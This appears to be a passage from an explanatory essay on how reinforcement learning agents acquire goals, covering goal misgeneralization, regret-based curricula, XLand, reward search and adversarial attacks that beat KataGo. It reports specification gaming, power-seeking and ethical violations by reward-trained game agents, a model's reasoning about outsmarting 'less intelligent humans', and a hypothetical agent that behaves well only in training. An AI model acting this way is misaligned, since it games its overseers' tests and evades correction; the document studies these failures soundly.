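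An agent can pursue a substitute goal even when it matches the intended goal imperfectly. In a maze game with cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When it was tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. The failure is similar to the one in Marklund's three-state example, where designers rewarded the means to a goal, except that here nobody rewarded keys. The agent came to pursue them because they had always been scarce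 during training.

### The order of tasks

Designers can write a curriculum by hand, starting with easy tasks and moving to harder ones as the agent improves. But someone has to judge what is easy for the agent, and a fixed sequence doesn't respond to its progress. A mixture of easy and hard levels, as in CoinRun, can partly replace a handwritten curriculum, because an agent learns from the easy levels first.

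Self-play produces a curriculum automatically. At first both players act randomly, and one that happens to make a slightly better move wins more often, so training makes that move common. Since the opponent is a copy, it now uses the move too, and the only way to win more is to find a counter to it. Training then makes the counter common. The successive strategies in hide-and-seek developed this way.

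Self-play mainly varies the opponent. If two copies of an agent raced each other through CoinRun for a billion games, the coin would still be at the end of every level, and both could learn to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

The order of tasks can also affect which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back for testing.

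The agent stayed attracted to the first object's features after the second stage of training, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent learned to value the second object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

It is harder to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched by colour, in 89% of 102 trials.

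### Choosing levels by regret

Designers can also have a program generate the levels. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, start from an environment with some features left open, such as the wall positions in a maze. The program then has to select which mazes to build.

Domain randomization places the walls at random, which seldom produces anything like a real maze. A program rewarded for making the agent fail can simply wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, uses regret instead, meaning the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned. Since nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent, called the antagonist. For a maze θ, the regret of the main agent, the protagonist, is

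regret = *U*(antagonist, θ) − *U*(protagonist, θ)

where *U* is an agent's total reward, which is higher if it reaches the goal sooner. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Maze | Protagonist's reward | Antagonist's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in plain sight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal behind one wall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Goal at the end of a long maze | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
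| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that minimises the protagonist's reward would choose the last maze, from which the protagonist can learn nothing. One that maximises regret would choose the second, which is the easiest maze the protagonist can't yet solve.

In each round, the level-building program designs a maze, and the protagonist and antagonist each attempt it several times. The program and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the negative of the regret. Once the protagonist masters the maze, the regret disappears, so the program has to design a harder one.

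The builder and antagonist have the same reward, so we can treat them as a single player in a two-player zero-sum game against the protagonist, and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. Training may never reach an equilibrium in which this pair jointly plays its best response, but Dennis and colleagues prove that if it does, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, one that makes its largest regret over all possible mazes as small as it can be.

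PAIRED did better than the alternatives on hard mazes that people had designed. Its agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials and the Maze maze in 18%. Agents trained against a program that minimised their reward solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze. Agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

### A curriculum that corrects the goal

PAIRED was meant to make agents more capable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to make them learn the right goal. A mouse that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, because it could have had the cheese. A program that searches for levels with high regret should therefore find ones where the cheese is elsewhere, even without being given any information about corners.

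Their theory sorts levels by whether they can distinguish the true goal from a proxy, a goal that resembles the true one during training. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and assume all other levels are non-distinguishing. Scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

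Ordinary training maximises average reward, but in practice it stops short of the maximum by a small amount ε. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at this agent. After deployment, the agent can lose more than β*C*. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and *C* = 0.9, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training and can lose more than 0.9 after deployment. The theorem shows that such an agent can be within ε of the maximum in training, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

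Minimax-regret training minimizes the agent's regret on the worst mix of levels an adversary can choose. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix. In the example, it would lose no more than 0.02 after deployment, however common the distinguishing levels became.

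The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The training environment must be able to produce the levels that expose the proxy, and the reward must be correct on those levels, but the designers needn't know what the proxy is. The adversary must also find the worst mix of levels, and the bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. If the agent can't observe the whole level, the bound must also allow for regret that no policy could avoid.

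Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

| World | True goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
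| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is clearly not a general rule.

They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay draws random levels and keeps replaying those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did best when they gave it exact regret values, computed by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. With those values, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

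The methods failed in two ways. If distinguishing levels were too rare, the program seldom or never found one to replay. ACCEL's edits didn't help with this in the main experiments, because the researchers had prevented them from turning a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if none of the original levels were distinguishing.

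The other failures came from poor estimates of regret. Outside small test worlds, nobody can compute the best possible score for each level, so the program used the agent's best score so far on that level instead. In Keys and Chests, an agent that hoards keys rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the program underestimated the best possible score and therefore the regret. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse in that world than domain randomization.

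Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, likewise found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, especially in larger environments, and they propose a better estimate. Other researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels for "learnability", favouring those the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. That could be a poor choice for correcting goals, because if a mouse never reaches the cheese after the cheese has been moved, the program could discard those levels as too hard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied how selecting for learnability affects goal misgeneralization.

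### Who decides what the tasks can be?

The broadest test of varied training without human demonstrations began with XLand, a 3D world that DeepMind built to train agents from scratch. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a landscape, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Each goal is a logical formula built from physical relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or see an opponent. The formulas allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

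Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent at a given stage of training to learn much from. So before using a task, the system had the agent and a player that acted at random try it ten times each. It kept the task if the agent rarely scored very high but usually beat the random player, and if the random player did badly. The system trained several agents in parallel and adjusted the thresholds for these three conditions by copying the settings of the agents that performed best.

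After five generations of training, the final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve. It could play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never seen in training. Without the task filter, its score on the harder tasks fell by about 65%.

XLand also avoids CoinRun's ambiguity to some extent, because the agent receives a formula for its goal as input, and the goal changes from task to task. No single target, such as the right-hand wall, earns reward in every task, so the agent has to use the formula. Stooke and colleagues tested this by changing the goal partway through a game. The agent did almost as well as one that had started afresh with the new goal. People can therefore choose this agent's goal after training, if they can write it as one of XLand's formulas.

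XLand's reward depends only on the physical state of the world at each moment. A formula can reward a player for holding a sphere, but the reward can't depend on whether the player borrowed or stole it, because promises and permission depend on what happened earlier. Players also can't see one another's goals. Designers can make two players cooperate by giving them the same formula, but no formula rewards a player for finding out another player's goal.

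People also shaped what the agent learned by what they left out of the landscapes. None of the training worlds contained a pit without an exit. When the researchers put an object on the far side of such a pit, which the agent could cross only by building a ramp, it fell in and stayed there. They suggest that it assumed it could not get trapped, and no change to its goal would have corrected this.

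*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. It adds hidden rules for combining objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent learns to work out these rules by experiment about as quickly as trained human players do. Its goals are still conditions on the physical state.

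Newer systems leave more of the choice of tasks to programs. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generates tasks and levels together, instead of varying the levels for a fixed task. *SPADE* (2026) describes an earlier system, OMNI, which uses a pretrained model to judge which proposed tasks are interesting enough to learn. This can widen the range of tasks, but it also reintroduces human judgements, because such models learned what is interesting largely from human writing.

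### What the pool of opponents changes

For a single agent, the other players are part of the task. Their behaviour can make two goals indistinguishable during training, just as the position of a coin can. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert program that knew the order. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits, but it learned to follow the expert. When they replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that program too. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

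One proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, so that following a partner works only when that partner is reliable. Pure self-play provides little of this variety because the partner is always a copy of the agent. The copy is about as competent as the agent, and trusting it may never do any harm. The cooking agents trained with varied partners had a similar advantage when they worked with people.

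AlphaStar trained its agents in a league, a growing collection of past agents for new ones to play against. The pool for XLand began with one player that did nothing and another that acted at random, and the best agent of each generation then joined it. A league helps in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that trains only against the latest version can forget how to beat an older one. But the pool still contains only strategies that training happened to produce, and even superhuman Go programs trained by self-play can lose to opponents trained specifically to attack them.

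Stooke and colleagues tested the final generation of agents at 13 points in its training to see how it treated other players. In one game, two players each needed to move a sphere, and an agent could choose the sphere that the other player didn't need. Agents paired with copies of themselves did this more often as training went on, although it earned them no more reward on average. They had never trained against these copies, so this considerate habit, which nobody had written into a reward, must have come from other games.

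In a version of the game Chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, agents from later in training cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate weaker versions from early in training. The researchers suggest that it may be hard to cooperate with a less capable partner. If so, an agent might also try to dominate a slow or clumsy human, and training only against equals would not reveal this.

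### Can varied training find what designers overlook?

Designers can easily randomise the coin's position once they notice that it never moves. But Shah and colleagues argue that designers cannot anticipate every kind of variety that will matter, because countless features stay fixed throughout training. In one of their hypothetical cases, an assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings. Once the pandemic begins, it keeps booking tables even though the user would prefer a video call.

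Regret-based design answers part of this objection. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the adversary usually picked out the levels that showed corners or keys were misleading, without being told that they were. The designers needed much less foresight, because they only had to make the cheese movable and didn't have to realise that its position mattered. The researchers also expect the method to improve with AI capabilities, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare situations in which an agent goes wrong.

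But the adversary can search only the levels that the designers' program can generate, so it could find XLand's inescapable pits only if the program could build them. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical agent that is sophisticated enough to notice a difference between training and deployment, and that behaves well only in training. Its regret would be zero on every level the adversary tried.

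Regret is also measured with the reward that people wrote. If that reward has no penalty for ramming, a racing agent that rams an opponent and wins has no regret, so an adversary would never build a track to correct the ramming.

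## What do researchers' tests and choices select for?

If a racing agent's reward has no penalty for ramming, training won't teach it to stop ramming, but researchers can watch it race and discard that run. They usually train several versions of an agent, save copies of each along the way, called checkpoints, and keep only a few. When they select among the policies that training has produced, they can use different standards from the reward that shaped those policies.

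In AlphaGo Zero, the reward and the 55% threshold for replacing the best network both measured winning, so the threshold added no new aim. It did guard against bad luck in training. In a match of 400 games, a network no better than the old one would win more than 55% only about 2% of the time. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, which had no such threshold, still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

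Selection can add more when several policies earn the same reward. A single agent trained from scratch has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching people on ten arbitrary conventions, but a designer could train 1,024 agents, test each with people and keep the best fit. The chance that at least one matches all ten is about 63%. Choosing one of *n* runs conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, so each further convention doubles the number of runs needed. Selection therefore suits a few important properties better than a long list of customs.

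### Searching for a reward

Researchers can also select the reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start with a fitness function *F*, which scores an agent's whole history *h*, including its early mistakes. The optimal reward is the one whose agent scores best on average:

*r*\* = argmax over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *R* is the set of candidate rewards, and *h* is what happens when the agent learns from reward *r* in an environment drawn at random from some range. Singh and colleagues meant this partly as an account of animals, where *F* is reproductive success and *r* is what an animal finds rewarding.

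The obvious candidate for *r*\* is a reward for whatever *F* counts, but in their first experiment other rewards did better. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. However, the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

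| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind, and the size had to be about right. Some rewards favored avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent drank constantly and ate too little. The penalty helps because the agent has limited time. It could eventually learn from its meals alone that drinking is useful, but with the penalty it learns to drink much sooner.

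The search therefore produced an agent rewarded for something its designers didn't score. In a world with no food, that agent would still get the most reward by going to the water. Another experiment came close to testing this. Food appeared inside boxes, but in one version there was none for the first 10,000 steps. The best of over 54,000 rewards favoured opening boxes, so the agent kept opening them before there was any food and was ready when it arrived. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity.

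With such a search, designers no longer need to know which intermediate steps to reward. But they have tested the chosen reward only in the environments they searched over, and elsewhere it may lead the agent away from *F*.

### Rewards evolved to win matches

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied a similar search to capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). The team that captures more flags in five minutes wins. The agents saw the screen and the points the game awards for events such as capturing a flag, and played each game on a newly generated map.

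DeepMind trained 30 agents together, with no human games to imitate. Each agent *p* had its own function *w*ₚ for converting game points ρ into reward. Reinforcement learning trained its policy to maximise

*J*(inner) = E[Σ γᵗ*w*ₚ(ρₜ)]

while an outer process adjusted *w*ₚ and the learning settings to maximise

*J*(outer) = probability that agent *p*'s team wins

The outer process selected agents by replacing those that performed poorly with altered copies of better ones, including their reward functions. OpenAI's team set the reward values for Dota 2 by hand, whereas this process kept reward values only if they helped an agent win. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and one with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below strong human players.

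On average, two of the evolved agents captured 16 more flags per game than two experienced human players. A pair of professional game testers practised against two fixed agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games. The agents reacted faster at short range and aimed better, but they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, mentions a survey in which people rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants. Nobody had selected the agents for collaboration, but their teammates in training came from the whole population, so an agent that worked well with different partners won more often. People may also have found a teammate collaborative because their team was winning.

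The choice of checkpoint can change how an agent treats its teammates. Midway through training, the capture-the-flag agents learned to follow a teammate carrying the flag, but they later stopped doing so. They defended their home base most often towards the end. A designer who had stopped training earlier would have kept an agent with different habits. Testing only the agent's strength would not have shown whether people preferred those habits.

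### What is left for people to choose?

The search can also cover the learning rule, the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. DeepMind's researchers wrote AlphaZero's rule by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that discovered one. This rule, Disco57, outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked on benchmarks not used in the search, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). Another search with more varied environments found a stronger rule.

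Agents using the discovered rule learn to make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions captured features of upcoming events, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices would be. They suggest that automated methods may eventually lead the design of such algorithms.

People still choose the environments, the reward in each one and the score the search uses to compare learning rules. A learning rule, like an architecture, probably affects competence most. It could also affect which of several equally rewarded goals a network learns first, and a search that scores rules only by the reward earned in training does not select for the intended goal.

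Once a program searches for the reward or the algorithm, the designers' intentions depend heavily on the test that picks the winner. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, extend Singh's formula to written instructions:

*R*\* ∈ argmax over *R* of *S*(*L*(*E*, *R*), *I*)

*L* is a learning algorithm that produces a policy from environment *E* and reward *R*, and *S* scores how well the policy's behaviour fits instruction *I*. An earlier system, Eureka, has a language model write reward functions, trains a policy on each and keeps the one with the best numerical results. When instructed to make a simulated humanoid walk up to a package and push it to a target, Eureka produced one that threw the package there. Throwing and pushing both count as delivery, so selection did not filter out this specification gaming.

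Lee's team added a model that watches videos of each policy and grades it on every step of the instruction. On four humanoid tasks, their system followed instructions better than Eureka and completed about as many tasks. However, one GPT model used videos to choose the rewards, and another used videos to grade the final behaviour. If both models miss a fault, the selection process won't remove it and the reported grade won't reflect it.

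### Choosing the best of many runs

A test that is good enough for judging one agent may mislead when researchers use it to pick the best of many. Suppose the true quality *q* of each run follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test gives a score *s* = *q* + *e*, where *e* is luck with the same distribution. The expected quality of a run with score *s* is then

E[*q* | *s*] = *s* · σ²(*q*)/(σ²(*q*) + σ²(*e*)) = *s*/2

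so on average half of the winner's lead is luck. Testing the winner again would reveal this. Choosing from more runs still helps, though by less than the scores suggest.

Now suppose the test has no luck in it but contains a loophole. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures it exactly, except that one run in 100 has learned a trick that earns a perfect score of 1 and is worth 0. If any run has the trick, it wins. The best of *n* honest runs has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1), so the average quality of the winner is

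0.99ⁿ · *n*/(*n* + 1)

| Runs to choose from | Luck: winner's score | Luck: winner's quality | Loophole: winner's score | Loophole: winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the loophole, selecting from about ten runs works best. Beyond that, the winner's score keeps rising while its quality falls, and retesting doesn't help because the trick works again. The example exaggerates by assuming that the trick is worthless and that honest runs can't match its score. But it shows how stronger selection can make the result worse even when 99% of the runs are honest.

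### What KataGo's ratings missed

A test can also fail because it leaves something out. KataGo's training site rates the program's networks using about two million games they have played against one another, which may mildly inflate the ratings, according to the site. These games can show which network is stronger in ordinary play, but they can't expose a weakness that none of the networks can exploit.

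In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find such weaknesses. The attacker started from random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query this network but not inspect its parameters. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved, and then let KataGo search further ahead.

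The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. Under the mechanical Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo's territory didn't count where the attacker had left stones inside it. Ordinary human scoring would probably have prevented these losses.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Training the attacker further against this protected version produced the cyclic attack. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts victory with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

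This attacker won 97.3% of games against the unprotected KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

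In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the attacks, KataGo's developer explained that the network gets too little practice with ring-shaped groups because they seldom occur in self-play. The developer added that the network's experience with other large groups doesn't carry over well enough. As with DORA, von Neumann's guarantee doesn't cover KataGo's approximate play.

Winning at Go is easy to measure, and KataGo's ratings measured it correctly, but they were misleading because the pool of opponents was too narrow. A test of an agent's manners would have the same problem, and someone would also have to define good manners.

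### Can training remove the weakness?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was in progress. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations.

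Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each.

| Defence | KataGo or other defender's simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 KataGo | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 KataGo | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
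| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer doesn't use the convolutional layers that KataGo and AlphaZero share. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch to roughly the level of top human players, and it was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. They conclude that convolution doesn't cause the vulnerability and that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself may not explore enough.

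The gift attack exploits an unrelated weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The defences did increase the computing power that attacks required. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks on KataGo impractical. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. The project has released stronger networks since, most recently in April 2026, so it is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is today.

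In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently didn't use a cyclic attack, so his win doesn't settle the matter.

The nine-round experiment shows how easily a test can give false confidence when the agent has already trained against it. The final defender beat all eight attackers from earlier rounds, so a laboratory that used them as its final test would have approved it. Tseng's team then trained another attacker without using any of those eight. With less than 5% of the defender's computing power, the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations, though it won only 4% at 4,096. Testing against an opponent from outside the defender's training revealed how little of its skill against familiar attackers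 carried over.

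## How do pretrained language models get human values, and does self-play wear them away?

KataGo's networks learned Go only from their own games, and attackers beat them in positions those games seldom reached. A pretrained language model starts from much broader data, a huge amount of text written mostly by people. Developers can then train it by self-play too, which may change whatever it picked up about human values.

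### What human text supplies

The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token *x*ₜ, given the tokens before it, and pretraining adjusts the parameters to make this sum smaller:

−Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The sum is small when the network gives a high probability to what the writer wrote next. Writing is a human behavior, so pretraining amounts to imitating human demonstrations on a vast scale.

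Predicting text well requires knowing a lot about what people approve of. A story about a passenger who finds a wallet on a bus continues differently if she hands it to the driver than if she pockets it. XLand's formulas could not express the difference between a borrowed sphere and a stolen one, but ordinary prose often does. Text also records arbitrary conventions, such as those the H-group uses to play Hanabi.

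Pretraining also gives people and the model a common language, so people can make requests in everyday words. AlphaZero has no input for requests, such as one for a gentler game, and XLand's agents accept goals only as formulas.

A model that continues a patient teacher's letter has to continue it patiently, because writers and their characters have fairly consistent traits. Developers rely on this when they train a model to answer as a helpful assistant. People also write out proofs, plans and second thoughts, and a model can produce similar text before it answers. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, leaves a record of moves and visit counts but no reasons for the moves.

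The same text also contains fraudulent letters, propaganda and the thoughts of fictional murderers. The sum above doesn't favour honest letters over fraudulent ones, so a good predictor learns to continue both.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early test of reward-trained agents and language models in the same games. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios. The player chooses an action in each scenario, and labels record whether it involves behaviour such as deception, killing or seeking power. Pan's team trained some agents by reinforcement learning to score well and prompted GPT-4 to play the games too. The reward-trained agents tended towards harmful and power-seeking behaviour.

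*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games, with the small open model Llama 2 7B in place of GPT-4. It reports harm on a scale where 100 is the amount done by an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Points | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
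| Reward-trained | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Reward-trained, with "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Language model, asked to act ethically | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 |

The reward-trained agent committed 62% more violations than the random one. The language model committed about as many as the random agent, but it also scored about as many points, so it may have committed fewer than the reward-trained agent because it lacked skill. It committed more violations per point than the reward-trained agent, though this measure is crude because violations add up over a playthrough whether or not they earn points. The language model was also a small one from 2023, so we can't infer from it how a capable model would behave.

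The reward-trained agent also built on a pretrained language model. It processed the games' text with DeBERTa, a network pretrained on text, so some knowledge of human values was probably available to it. Game points didn't reward using that knowledge, so the artificial conscience added an incentive. A DeBERTa model predicted how harmful each action was, and training lowered the estimated value of the actions it flagged. The agent kept 93% of its points, while its excess violations fell by about nine-tenths.

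Training a network to recognise violations is easier than getting a language model to avoid them. Mujtaba and colleagues trained another pretrained network on labelled scenarios to identify various kinds of harm, and it averaged 89% accuracy. Asking the language model to act ethically worked less well and less consistently. The model stole less, but deceived about as often as before and spied slightly more.

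### Absolute Zero, step by step

Self-play needs some way to tell success from failure, which is hard in conversation but easy in programming, because a computer can run the code. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to have a language model set and solve its own exercises:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier exercises and an instruction to write a different one, consisting of a short Python program and an input. The only example at the very start is a program that returns its input unchanged.
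2. A computer runs the program. It rejects the exercise if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output.
3. The model sees the exercise with one part missing. It has to work out the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from sample inputs and outputs and a short description.
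4. The computer checks the answer by running the code. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
5. The model also earns a reward for setting the exercise, which depends on the share *s* of several attempts in which it finds the solution. The reward is 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts a single set of parameters for both roles.

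The formula in the fifth step gives the highest reward to the hardest exercises that the model can still solve occasionally, although Zhao and colleagues describe the step as favouring exercises of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, an exercise solved once gets a reward of 0.875, one solved four times gets 0.5, and one never solved gets 0. PAIRED used regret for a similar purpose.

The method raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, though it trained the model only on code. The model's overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its size, which was trained on problems chosen by people.

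"Zero data" here means that nobody supplied exercises or answers. The published algorithm starts with a pretrained language model. People also chose Python, wrote the instructions for each kind of exercise, listed the forbidden packages and set the rewards. The instructions describe the exercise as an IQ test for a "test subject" and ask for creativity.

The choice of pretrained model also affected the outcome. The coding model started behind the general-purpose model in mathematics, at 23.9 against 27.5, and finished slightly ahead. Llama-3.1-8B, which started weaker, gained much less than the Qwen models. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several newer models to invent 1,000 tasks each without any examples. The resulting collections differed markedly, which the researchers attribute to differences in pretraining.

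SPICE, a related system, has a model draw its exercises from a collection of documents. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as continued dependence on human text. Absolute Zero also depends on human text, but its model is trained on that text before self-play begins.

### The "uh-oh moment"

During training, the version based on Llama-3.1-8B sometimes produced reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues. They published one example, from step 132, and called it an "uh-oh moment". Asked to invent a program whose output would be hard to predict, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

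This reads more like a puzzle-setter showing off than a plan against people, though it sounds like such a plan out of context, because the instructions had asked for a difficult test. The program would have been a puzzle regardless of what the model wrote about it.

Zhao and colleagues mention several such cases but give no count, and they don't compare the trained model with the original Llama on the same instruction. The phrase could therefore have come from the pretraining data, which includes many boastful villains. Yu and colleagues warn that self-play might amplify reasoning of this kind. That is possible, because the reward depends on the exercise and the answer, not on the attitude the model expresses in its reasoning, but one sample can't show that it happened.

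### When no computer can check the answer

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, extended self-play to ordinary requests. One model alternates between a Challenger, which writes requests *q*, and a Solver, which writes answers *a*. In the basic version they play a zero-sum game:

min over Challenger of max over Solver of E[*R*(*q*, *a*)]

The Challenger gains when the Solver's answers score badly, so it looks for requests the Solver handles poorly. *R* comes from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Reward models usually learn from human preferences.

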